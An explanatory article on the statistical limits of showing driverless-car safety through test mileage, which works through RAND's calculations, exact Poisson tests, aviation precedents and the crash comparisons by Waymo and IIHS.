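# Statistical limits on demonstrating the safety of autonomous physical systems by testing

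## Failure rates, miles driven and the human driver as yardstick

An autonomous physical system is a software-controlled machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each movement. Driverless cars have the longest record and the best statistics. Other examples are robots that carry goods, clean floors or handle objects in homes and workplaces. Some companies now want to build general-purpose robots, which would do many kinds of task in places not specified in advance. Engineers train much of the software in these machines on data instead of writing a rule for every situation. They cannot tell what a machine will do on an unfamiliar street just by reading its code, so much of the evidence for its safety has to come from testing.

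Testing a whole driverless car is much harder than testing one of its parts. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, contrasts driverless cars with curtain airbags, which manufacturers can test in a laboratory across a range of temperatures and impacts because they know the conditions of use in advance. Developers can't know every condition an automated car will meet, so they drive it in real traffic, almost always with a trained operator ready to take over, and work out afterwards whether it would have crashed without the operator's help. The worst failures are rare even among human drivers, so a test can go on for a long time without encountering one.

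### Rates, exposure and the ladder of severity

A failure rate is the expected number of harmful events of a stated kind per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use over which those events are counted. For cars the natural unit is the mile; for a robot arm or a household robot it may be the hour or the task. In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, which gives 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

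A failure count means little without the number of miles driven. Kalra and Paddock cite Google's early fleet, which drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, none of them fatal. At the human fatality rate, about 0.014 deaths would be expected over that distance. Human drivers would almost certainly have killed nobody either, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence that the cars were safer.

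The rate also depends on how bad an event must be before it counts. Kalra and Paddock used these rates for US drivers:

| Kind of event | Events per 100 million miles | Average distance between events |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 190 | about 530,000 miles |
| Reported injuries | 77 | about 1.3 million miles |
| Deaths | 1.09 | about 92 million miles |

For each death there are about 70 reported injuries and 175 reported crashes. A fleet can therefore record enough crashes to analyze within months, but still be years away from recording enough deaths.

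Official figures are also least accurate for the common events, because many minor crashes never reach the police. Allowing for that, Kalra and Paddock put the true rates at perhaps 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit body, estimates 13.1 million crashes of all kinds in 2024, against a police-reported total of 6.18 million. Death counts also depend on the definition used. For 2024, the council counts 42,789 people who died within a year of the crash, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, counts 39,254 who died within 30 days.

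The official fatality rate has changed considerably since 2013. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), it rose to 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021, was 1.19 in 2024 and fell to an estimated 1.10 in 2025. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026) gives the most recent rate, 1.02 for January to June 2026, with an estimated 16,750 deaths. This is not comparable with the full-year rates because the rate is usually lower in the first half of the year. In 2025 it was 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for the whole year. The 2025 full-year rate happens to be close to the 1.09 on which Kalra and Paddock's results rest, but 1.09 remains the right figure for discussing those results.

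### Which human drivers, on which roads

Death rates vary widely within the national average. NHTSA estimates that in 2025 Rhode Island had 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles and New Mexico 1.59. Kalra and Paddock note that motorcyclists die at about 20 times the overall rate, and that excluding them would lower the human rate and so raise the number of miles needed to show that a car matches it. The average also includes drunk drivers. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) attributes 30 percent of that year's deaths to crashes in which a driver was over the alcohol limit. A car with a lower death rate than the average driver may therefore still be less safe than a sober, attentive driver.

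The fatality rate also depends on vehicle design and emergency medicine, so it can fall without anyone driving better. Kalra and Paddock report that much of the decline since 1994, when the rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, came from improvements in vehicle design.

These differences matter because most automated cars do not drive everywhere. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions for which its makers designed it, such as roads, weather, speeds and time of day. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, takes its definition from the engineering society SAE. Standardland's *ODD*, another glossary entry, gives the example of a vehicle that operates only inside a mapped area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. iTeh's *Road Vehicles*, a catalogue entry for an international standard, notes that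 the domain has no limits for a car that can drive itself anywhere. Kalra and Paddock had that unrestricted kind in mind, so they compared it with all American driving. A vehicle confined to slow city streets needs a human benchmark from similar streets, which researchers have to build with some care.

### How rare events fall by chance

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars is exactly as deadly as American drivers were in 2013. Over 100 million miles one expects 1.09 deaths, but nobody can die 0.09 times, and the actual number will vary from one stretch of 100 million miles to the next. The Poisson model describes that variation. If λ is the failure rate per mile and *n* the number of miles, the probability of exactly *k* events is

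P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

With λn = 1.09, the chance of no deaths is e^(−1.09), or 0.34. The chance of one death is about 37 percent, of two about 20 percent, and of three or more about 10 percent. So a fleet as safe as human drivers would finish 100 million miles without a death about one time in three, and a fleet twice as deadly would do so about one time in nine.

The model assumes that the rate stays constant over the exposure and that events are independent, so one crash makes another neither more nor less likely. Some engineers prefer to treat each mile, task or demand on the system as a separate trial with a fixed chance of failure, as Kalra and Paddock do for the case of no failures. Both approaches share these assumptions and, for events as rare as road deaths, give practically the same numbers.

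Neither assumption is quite true. In 2025 the monthly US rate ranged from 1.03 in February to 1.19 in August, by NHTSA's estimate. A rate that varies from road to road does not by itself invalidate the calculation, because independent events on a mixture of roads still follow the Poisson formula, with the average rate for that mixture. The error comes from applying the result to a different mixture, such as using a result from dry suburban streets for rural highways in winter. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) adds that software updates and changing environments can break both assumptions, so miles driven with an old version may be weak evidence about a new one.

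Deaths are not fully independent, because one crash can kill several people. In 2024, 39,254 people died in 36,297 fatal crashes, according to NHTSA. If deaths in our imaginary fleet clustered to the same degree, the chance of driving 100 million miles without a death would be about 37 percent instead of 34, a difference too small to matter. A software fault shared by every car in a fleet violates independence much more seriously, because it can make many cars fail in the same way at once.

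### Confidence and the two ways to be wrong

Suppose the fleet's true rate is unknown and it has driven 100 million miles without a death. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a run with no deaths would have only a 5 percent chance. That rate is 3.0 deaths per 100 million miles, since e^(−3.0) is about 0.05. An evaluator can therefore report, with 95 percent confidence, a rate of at most 3.0. This limit is nearly three times the human rate, so the run is too short to show, at that confidence, that the fleet is as safe as human drivers.

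The confidence level is how often the method would capture the true rate if one repeated the whole test many times. It is not the probability that this particular fleet's true rate is below 3.0. Calculating that probability also requires stating what one believed about the fleet before the test.

The choice of confidence level can decide the outcome. Levels of 95 and 99 percent are common, but Kalra and Paddock report that the car industry sometimes uses 50 percent for components. At 50 percent, the same 100 million miles without a death give an upper limit on the death rate of 0.69 per 100 million miles, so the fleet would count as safer than human drivers. But a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would drive that far without a death one time in three.

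A test that compares the fleet with human drivers can produce a false positive, suggesting that the cars are safer when they are not, or a false negative, failing to show that they are safer when they are. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that exists, so a test with 80 percent power misses a real difference one time in five. Kalra and Paddock consider false positives more alarming, but they also take false negatives seriously because these may delay a technology that would save lives.

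Under a simple rule, the fleet is declared safer than human drivers if it causes no deaths during the test. The Poisson formula gives the chance that fleets with different death rates would pass.

| True fatality rate of the fleet | Chance of passing over 100 million miles | Chance of passing over 300 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the human rate (2.18) | 11% | 0.1% |
| Equal to the human rate (1.09) | 34% | 4% |
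| 20 percent below it (0.87) | 42% | 7% |
| Half of it (0.55) | 58% | 20% |

A fleet that only matches human drivers has a 34 percent chance of driving 100 million miles without a death, and a fleet that is a fifth safer has a 42 percent chance, so a rule that passes fleets with no deaths over that distance barely distinguishes them. Tripling the distance brings the false positive rate below 5 percent, but it also fails 93 percent of the safer fleets, because even they will probably kill someone in 300 million miles. To reduce both errors, a test has to allow some deaths and run much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take billions of miles.

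### Three questions that sound alike

Public debate often confuses three separate questions: how safe a system is, whether it is safer than people, and whether it is safe enough to release.

The answer to "How safe is it?" is a rate with a margin of error, such as 0.9 to 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. This answer doesn't require a comparison with human drivers, so a manufacturer could give one even for a machine that does work no person has ever done.

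Testing whether autonomous vehicles are safer than people requires a human failure rate, and that rate is uncertain. Kalra and Paddock treated it as known to keep their mileage estimates as low as possible, but they noted that a single year's count is only an estimate, injuries and crashes are under-reported, and human performance changes. A fleet with a steady rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles would have been safer than the average American driver in 2021, when the human rate was 1.38, and more dangerous in 2025, when it was 1.10. A fleet may also be safer than human drivers without its developer being able to prove it. *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes much of the difficulty to proving safety, because developers measure it in different ways and there is no clear agreement on how to do so meaningfully.

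Deciding whether an automated car is safe enough requires a judgment about acceptable risk, so test driving alone cannot settle it. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) predicted that some people would accept no risk at all. A later RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*, compared road deaths over time under two policies, one that releases automated cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver and one that waits until they are nearly perfect. The choice between such thresholds depends partly on how one weighs deaths during the wait against deaths that the machines cause.

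Others object to any threshold that rests on an average. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* treats fewer deaths per mile as a minimum condition that is not enough to make the risk socially acceptable. Koopman and Widen, writing for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, also ask that the cars not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive negligently. On their view, a fleet that cut total deaths by a fifth but killed more pedestrians would fail. A regulator might instead admit cars that are at worst slightly more dangerous than human drivers, expecting them to be safer in fact. Kalra and Paddock point out that this policy calls for a different statistical test, and possibly for fewer miles.

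## RAND's calculation of the miles needed

Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles of test driving it would take to support each of three claims about a fleet's death rate: that it is no higher than a stated limit, that it lies within 20 percent of an estimate, and that it is lower than the rate for human drivers. Some of these claims take far more miles than others. They treated the 2013 human rates as exact. To convert miles into years, they assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night all year at an average of 25 miles per hour, or 21.9 million miles a year. That was a generous assumption in 2016, when Google had 55 cars and Kalra and Paddock knew of no fleet as large as 100.

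### A run without a single death

The shortest test is one in which nothing goes wrong. Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile and R = 1 − F the chance of completing the mile without one. If the miles are independent, the chance of completing *n* of them in a row without a failure is R^n. An evaluator who wants confidence C that the true rate is below some limit has to drive so far that a fleet exactly at the limit would have a chance of only 1 − C of getting through without a failure. Setting R^n equal to 1 − C and solving for *n* gives

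n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For the human death rate, F is 1.09 × 10^(−8), and ln(R) is almost exactly −1.09 × 10^(−8). At 95 percent confidence, ln(1 − C) is −2.996. Dividing ln(1 − C) by ln(R) gives 275 million miles, or about 12.5 years for the imagined fleet. The same formula gives 64 million miles at 50 percent confidence and 423 million at 99 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the required distance is approximately 3 divided by the failure rate. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so at the same confidence level the fleet would need only 3.9 million miles, or two months, for reported injuries and 1.6 million miles, or one month, for reported crashes.

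Kalra and Paddock present these figures as a lower bound, because real cars will have failures. The test is also hard to pass, since a fleet would need a death rate about 13 times lower than that of human drivers to have an 80 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

### Measuring the rate to within 20 percent

A fleet that drives far enough will kill someone, and an evaluator can then estimate its death rate by dividing the number of deaths, *x*, by the number of miles, *n*. Chance makes a Poisson count vary by roughly its own square root, so a count of 100 will typically be off by about 10. When the count is above about 30, the Poisson distribution is close enough to the normal, bell-shaped distribution that a 95 percent confidence interval runs from x − 1.96√x to x + 1.96√x. As a fraction of the count, the margin on either side is 1.96/√x. For a margin of 20 percent,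 the evaluator therefore has to see

x = (1.96 / 0.20)² = 96 deaths

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, which the imagined fleet would need 400 years to drive. An exact Poisson calculation for 96 deaths over that distance gives a range of 0.88 to 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the approximate interval of 0.87 to 1.31. Halving the margin quadruples the distance. A margin of 10 percent requires 384 deaths over 35 billion miles, and a margin of 5 percent requires about 1,537 deaths over 141 billion miles.

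Estimating a fleet's death rate to within a given percentage requires the same number of deaths however safe the fleet is, but a safer fleet must drive more miles before that many occur. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have to drive 44 billion miles for an evaluator to estimate its rate to within 20 percent. Kalra and Paddock conclude that the better these cars get, the harder it is to measure their performance accurately. However, a larger advantage over human drivers takes fewer miles to detect.

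### Showing that the cars are safer than people

For the comparison, the fleet passes if the upper limit on its death rate falls below the human rate, H:

(x + 1.645√x) / n < H

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only the upper end of the range matters. If the fleet's true rate is λ, the expected number of deaths over *n* miles is λn. Putting that in place of *x* and solving for *n* gives

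n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))²

Kalra and Paddock suppose the fleet is really 20 percent safer than human drivers, so λ is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and H − λ is 0.218. The fleet would then need to drive about 5 billion miles, which would take 225 years. Over that distance it would kill about 43 people, compared with about 54 for human drivers.

Even then the fleet would have only an even chance of passing. The formula puts the pass mark at the number of deaths one expects from the fleet, and the actual number will be higher about half the time. To give the fleet an 80 percent chance, one adds a second multiplier, 0.842, which leaves room for bad luck:

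n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

This gives 11.3 billion miles, which would take the fleet 518 years to drive. Over that distance the fleet would kill about 99 people, and human drivers would kill about 124. The distances for deaths, injuries and crashes are below, with the years for 100 cars in parentheses.

| Claim at 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
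| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate known to within 20 percent, for a fleet at the human rate | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate below the human rate, for a fleet 20 percent safer, with 80 percent power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

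The 20 percent in the last row is an assumption about the fleet's true rate. Passing the test shows that the fleet is safer than human drivers, but not that it is 20 percent safer. Kalra and Paddock describe the test as demonstrating a rate 20 percent better than the human one, which is easy to misread. Showing an improvement of at least 20 percent would require a fleet that was more than 20 percent safer.

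This distinction helps explain why published mileages seem to contradict each other. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, lists 5 billion miles from RAND for a 20 percent improvement, 5 billion from Volvo for 50 percent, and 30 billion from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, for 99.9 percent. Under RAND's formula, a larger advantage takes fewer miles to demonstrate, so the Mobileye figure must mean something different. It is probably the distance needed to prove a 99.9 percent reduction, a much stronger claim than being safer than people.

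The required distance also depends on the safety standard a regulator sets. If the regulator admits cars that are up to 10 percent deadlier than human drivers, the limit in the formula rises from 1.09 to 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet that is really 20 percent safer than human drivers would then need 5 billion miles for 80 percent power, less than half the distance the stricter test requires.

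The size of the fleet's advantage has a much larger effect. If A is the fractional improvement on human drivers, so that λ = (1 − A)H, the formula for 80 percent power simplifies to

n = 567 million miles × (1 − A) / A²

When A is 0.2, the fraction (1 − A)/A² is 20, which gives the 11.3 billion miles above. When A is 0.05, the fraction is 380 and the distance is 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous" because 100 cars would take nearly 10,000 years to drive it. When A is 0.5, the fraction is 2 and the distance is 1.1 billion miles.

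### The formula for very safe fleets

For a fleet 80 percent safer than human drivers, (1 − A)/A² is 0.2/0.64, or 0.3125, and the formula gives 177 million miles. That is too few, because even a fleet with no deaths has to drive 275 million miles to show at 95 percent confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. After 177 million miles without a death, the upper limit on the fleet's death rate would be 3.0 divided by 177 million, or 1.69 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would drive that far without a death about 14 percent of the time, nearly three times the 5 percent risk of error that the formula is supposed to allow.

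The error comes from the normal approximation. It sets the margin for x deaths at 1.645√x, which is zero when there are no deaths, so a single mile without a death would appear to prove a death rate of zero. With two deaths, the approximate upper limit is 4.3 and the exact limit is 6.3. With 30 deaths, the gap is small, 39.0 against 40.7. Kalra and Paddock reserve the approximation for counts above 30 and mention that one can calculate an exact interval for smaller counts. But in their comparison formula, the expected number of deaths drops below 30 once the fleet is more than about 31 percent safer than human drivers, and they discuss improvements of up to 90 percent.

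An exact test uses the Poisson formula directly. One first decides how many deaths the fleet may cause and still pass, then finds the distance at which a fleet as deadly as human drivers would pass only 5 percent of the time. If the limit is two deaths, that fleet's expected number of deaths has to be 6.30, because

e^(−6.30) × (1 + 6.30 + 6.30²/2) = 0.05

Dividing 6.30 by the human death rate gives 578 million miles. Over that distance a fleet 80 percent safer than human drivers has 1.26 expected deaths, and its chance of causing no more than two is

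e^(−1.26) × (1 + 1.26 + 1.26²/2) = 0.87

Repeating the calculation for limits of zero and one shows why the test has to allow two.

| Deaths allowed | Miles | Chance that a fleet 80 percent safer passes | Chance that a fleet 50 percent safer passes | Chance that a fleet 20 percent safer passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 55% | 22% | 9% |
| 1 | 435 million | 75% | 31% | 11% |
| 2 | 578 million | 87% | 39% | 12% |

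So the shortest exact test with at least 80 percent power for this fleet is about 580 million miles long, more than three times the distance from the formula. The same procedure gives these results for other fleets:

| True improvement on human drivers | RAND's formula | Exact test | Deaths allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 215 billion miles | about 222 billion | about 2,300 |
| 20 percent | 11.3 billion | about 12.9 billion | about 120 |
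| 50 percent | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 12 |
| 80 percent | 177 million | 578 million | 2 |
| 90 percent | 70 million | 435 million | 1 |

The formula gives too few miles in every row, though the shortfall is minor when the improvement is small. This is partly because it uses the safer fleet's rate to estimate how much the count varies by chance. The risk of a false positive depends on the variation for a fleet at the human rate, which is larger.

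The mileage falls by a factor of about 500 between the first row and the last, so a single figure for the distance needed to prove a driverless car safe makes little sense without a stated safety level for the car. Even a perfect car needs at least 275 million miles to pass at 95 percent confidence. Kalra and Paddock claim that 100 cars could not practically drive the required distance for any improvement between 5 and 90 percent. At 90 percent, their own formula gives only about three years, which hardly supports the claim, but the exact test gives almost 20 years.

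Young also objects that the normal approximation is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes an exact method for zero to ten fatal crashes. He raises the mileage until the upper limit on the automated fleet's fatal crash rate falls just below the human rate. Using data from real fleets, he concludes that "only millions" of miles are typically enough in California, the United States as a whole and China. For Sweden he calculates 1.9 billion miles, because Swedish drivers have so few fatal crashes.

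Young's distances are in the millions of miles rather than the billions mainly because his criterion sets a confidence level but no power. RAND's calculation for a run without deaths does the same and also gives an answer in the millions. Exact statistics don't explain the reduction, since the exact test above takes more miles than RAND's formula for a fleet 20 percent safer than human drivers. Young also uses a less strict convention, called mid-P, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. With RAND's human rate and no deaths, that convention reduces 275 million miles to about 211 million.

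### An earlier version of the argument, from aviation

Engineers had met the same obstacle in aircraft software more than 20 years earlier. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, used the example of a flight-control system that may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion during a 10-hour flight, or once in 10 billion hours. At RAND's assumed 25 miles per hour, American drivers cause one death in about 3.7 million hours. The aviation standard is therefore about 2,700 times stricter, although it counts system failures instead of deaths.

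Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are there from the start. Butler and Finelli explain that it nevertheless fails at random as far as an observer can tell, because it receives a random sequence of inputs from the outside world and some of them trigger a fault. If each input has a chance *p* of causing a failure and the system receives K inputs per hour, the chance of a failure within *t* hours is

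1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

The model is the same as RAND's for miles driven without a failure, with inputs in place of miles. A tester running one copy of the system would need an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see one failure. Ten copies would take 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. A test that stops at the first failure also has very large error rates, so a convincing test would take longer. Butler and Finelli write that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than 10 copies.

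Butler and Finelli then considered ways to shorten the test, including fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. In an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, the failure rate of one program fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 as the researchers removed successive bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend line to those data and calculated that the program would reach the aviation standard after 23 fixes. But by then the bugs would be so rare that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For six programs, the equivalent figures ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even assuming the trend continued.

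Another approach was to run the inputs faster than real time. This works in principle for a system with few inputs. If the system receives one input a month and a computer can check each in a tenth of a second, the test takes only 16 days. A flight-control system receives 10 or more inputs a second, so this approach would save little time.

A third idea was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Testers could measure the failure rate of each version and multiply, but they would also have to show that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than independence would predict. Their programs failed often enough for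 joint failures to show up. Butler and Finelli point out that in a highly reliable system, two versions could fail together once in 10 million hours, and a tester would probably see no joint failure in 100 years. Ruling out such failures would take as long as testing the whole system directly.

They saw two ways out, to accept a lower reliability standard or to give up measuring reliability by experiment, and found neither "very appealing."

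### The argument in five premises

Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes RAND's argument as a simple piece of classical inference. It assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same, and it takes miles driven without an accident as the only evidence. Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, considers the conclusion correct on those terms. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

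1. The harms that matter are rare. For road deaths, the relevant rate is about one per 100 million miles or lower.
2. Only counted harms are evidence. To learn about the death rate, an evaluator has to count deaths.
3. Tests are independent samples of real use. The test miles resemble the miles that the cars will drive after release, and what happens on one mile does not affect the next.
4. The system does not change during the test or between the test and release.
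5. Regulators and developers need the answer before release.

If all five conditions hold, test driving cannot show before release that a fleet is as safe as human drivers, measured by deaths. Because only deaths count as evidence and deaths are rare, the evaluator needs at least 275 million miles at 95 percent confidence, and billions if the fleet is only somewhat safer than people. If the miles are independent and representative, the evaluator can use the Poisson formula and apply the result to later use. The evaluator can add up the miles only if the same version of the car drives them all. Because the answer is needed before release, a test fleet has to drive the miles. The 100 cars in RAND's calculation would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and five centuries to cover 11.3 billion.

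The argument depends on the size of the test fleet as well as on the statistics. In the same discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) called the 400-year figure "just silly" and asked why RAND had assumed only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody tests 100,000 cars before release. Jones added that Tesla has been selling over a million cars a year since 2020. Those cars belong to customers, so his calculation shows how quickly miles accumulate after cars go on sale.

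Strigini finds it useful to assume that nothing changes, because all the evidence is then relevant and the safety claim is tested under the best possible conditions. If the evidence is too weak even then, the claim is too optimistic. In the journal version of their report, Kalra and Paddock similarly note that developers will probably improve the cars as testing reveals faults, and that proving the changed technology safe may take still more miles. Allowing for uncertainty in the human death rate would also lengthen the test, though the random error in the national count is only about half a percent. Random error would matter more for a benchmark drawn from a few cities.

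The difficulty also does not depend on the school of statistics used. Ladkin observes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that similar calculations hold in a Bayesian framework, which starts from a stated belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. Strigini and Littlewood had already made the argument in Bayesian form in 1993, using airliners as their example.

### What RAND concluded

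Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot give developers enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release. Only crash rates seemed possible to assess this way, and that might take years. The journal article discloses that Kalra's husband was then a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project and states that neither he nor Google influenced the work.

The trade magazine Automotive Fleet quoted Paddock in 2016 as saying that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. Driverless cars have since gone much farther than that. She was clearly right about deaths, since human drivers would cause only about 0.1 deaths over that distance. But they would also cause 7.7 reported injuries, so whether her statement holds for injuries depends on how safe the cars are. An exact test that allows up to two injuries in 10 million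 miles would pass a fleet no safer than human drivers about 2 percent of the time, and a fleet 80 percent safer about 80 percent of the time. For a fleet only 20 percent safer, her statement holds for injuries as well.

RAND did not conclude that driverless cars are unsafe or that testing them is pointless. The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* criticizes journalists and commentators for turning a claim about road testing into the belief that these cars can never be tested. The post also understates the mileage needed for a car 10 percent better than human drivers. It attributes to Kalra a figure of hundreds of millions to a billion miles, but RAND's formula gives about 51 billion for 80 percent power.

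Kalra and Paddock wanted to supplement road testing with other methods, such as simulation, mathematical modeling, scenario tests and pilot studies. They warned that even with these methods, it might be impossible to establish the cars' safety before the public began using them. They therefore recommended pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability, and regulations that authorities review and revise as evidence accumulates.

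## The crash record of driverless cars so far

Most of the evidence on driverless cars in service comes from one company, Waymo. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020 and later added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million rider-only miles in those areas, meaning miles driven with no human driver in the vehicle and often no passenger either. It now drives over 4 million miles a week, so in less than six weeks it covers the distance that RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 test cars would drive in a year.

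Waymo reports that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.82 percent. Dividing 55 by 0.9482 gives 58 crashes expected from human drivers, which leaves 3 for Waymo.

| Kind of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction, with 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85 to 99) |
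| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85) |

The intervals come from the Poisson formula and treat the human rate as exactly known. A fleet with an expected 8.8 serious crashes over this distance would have three or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time. Since 8.8 is 15 percent of the 58 expected at the human rate, the reduction is probably at least 85 percent. Treating the human rate as known makes little difference here because people drive billions of miles in these cities, so nearly all the random error comes from Waymo's small counts.

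One of the three serious crashes happened in Phoenix, where Waymo estimated that human drivers would have had about 9.5, and two happened in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it estimated about 33. Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta had none, compared with estimates of about 10, 3.6 and 1.9 for human drivers. The Atlanta result is weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, because a fleet only as safe would have about a 15 percent chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash.

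The estimate has changed little as mileage has grown. At about 170 million miles Waymo reported 92 percent fewer serious crashes, and at 220 million Waymo (2026) reported 94 percent fewer. The 94 percent was also based on three serious crashes, so Waymo recorded no more over the additional 50 million miles. More could still be added, because Waymo takes injury severity from police reports that it has to request, and marks a crash as "unknown" until the report arrives.

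### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The 58 expected crashes are themselves an estimate, and the whole comparison depends on how Waymo arrived at it.

Waymo counts crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. If two people each drive 100 miles and then run into each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and then collides with somebody's car has the same record as either of them, but it would look twice as dangerous when compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. Nationally, police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which works out to 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used is a rate of crashes, so comparing a robotaxi fleet's crash reports with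 it would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

Crash counts for human drivers come from police records in the counties where Waymo operates, and their mileage comes from state traffic data. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its own cars use. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles so far.

Crash risk also varies within a city, so Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive. For example, if people drive half their miles downtown, where 6 cars crash per million miles, and half in the suburbs, where 2 do, the city average is 4. If a taxi fleet does 80 percent of its driving downtown, human drivers on the same routes would crash 5.2 times per million miles, which is the fairer benchmark. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day because the mileage data are yearly averages. Crash rates are generally higher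 late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than people do, the benchmark is too low and understates the robotaxis' advantage.

The largest correction is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the true number is about 1.47 times the recorded one (1/0.68). Waymo raises the human rate for reported injuries by this factor. Without the correction, human drivers would have about 696 expected injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may not fit its cities and that it has no good way to calculate the estimate's margin of error. Waymo does not correct the figures for serious injuries and airbags. Some of those crashes probably go unreported too, so the reductions there may be slightly understated.

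Waymo (2025) says it has stopped comparing its minor crashes with those of human drivers because no human data follow the revised federal reporting rules for automated cars. Until June 2025, operators had to report any contact that caused damage, however slight, while police records of human crashes start at a much higher threshold. Operators must now report a crash without injuries only if the damage exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something.

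Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a review of the company's crash reports in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes one example. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. Four vehicles got around it. A fifth, an SUV, hit a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain. Police databases don't list untouched vehicles either, so the rule applies equally to human drivers. But driverless cars may cause more of these crashes than people do, by stopping where other drivers don't expect it, and the comparison would miss that.

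### The Insurance Institute's comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison using a different method. Its preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which has been submitted to a journal, starts with the 1,692 records that operators filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents. The researchers then excluded those that happened off public roads, were not really crashes or occurred while a person was driving, which left 736.

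The three researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They did this instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report. At least two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, or 22 percent. These judgments are subjective, but they agree somewhat with the federal records, which mention police involvement in 68 percent of the crashes coded as reportable and 16 percent of those coded as not reportable.

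Waymo's cars accounted for 64 of the 159 with no human driver aboard, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers covered 222 billion miles on surface streets in the same urban areas.

| Crashed vehicles per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 60 to 75% lower |
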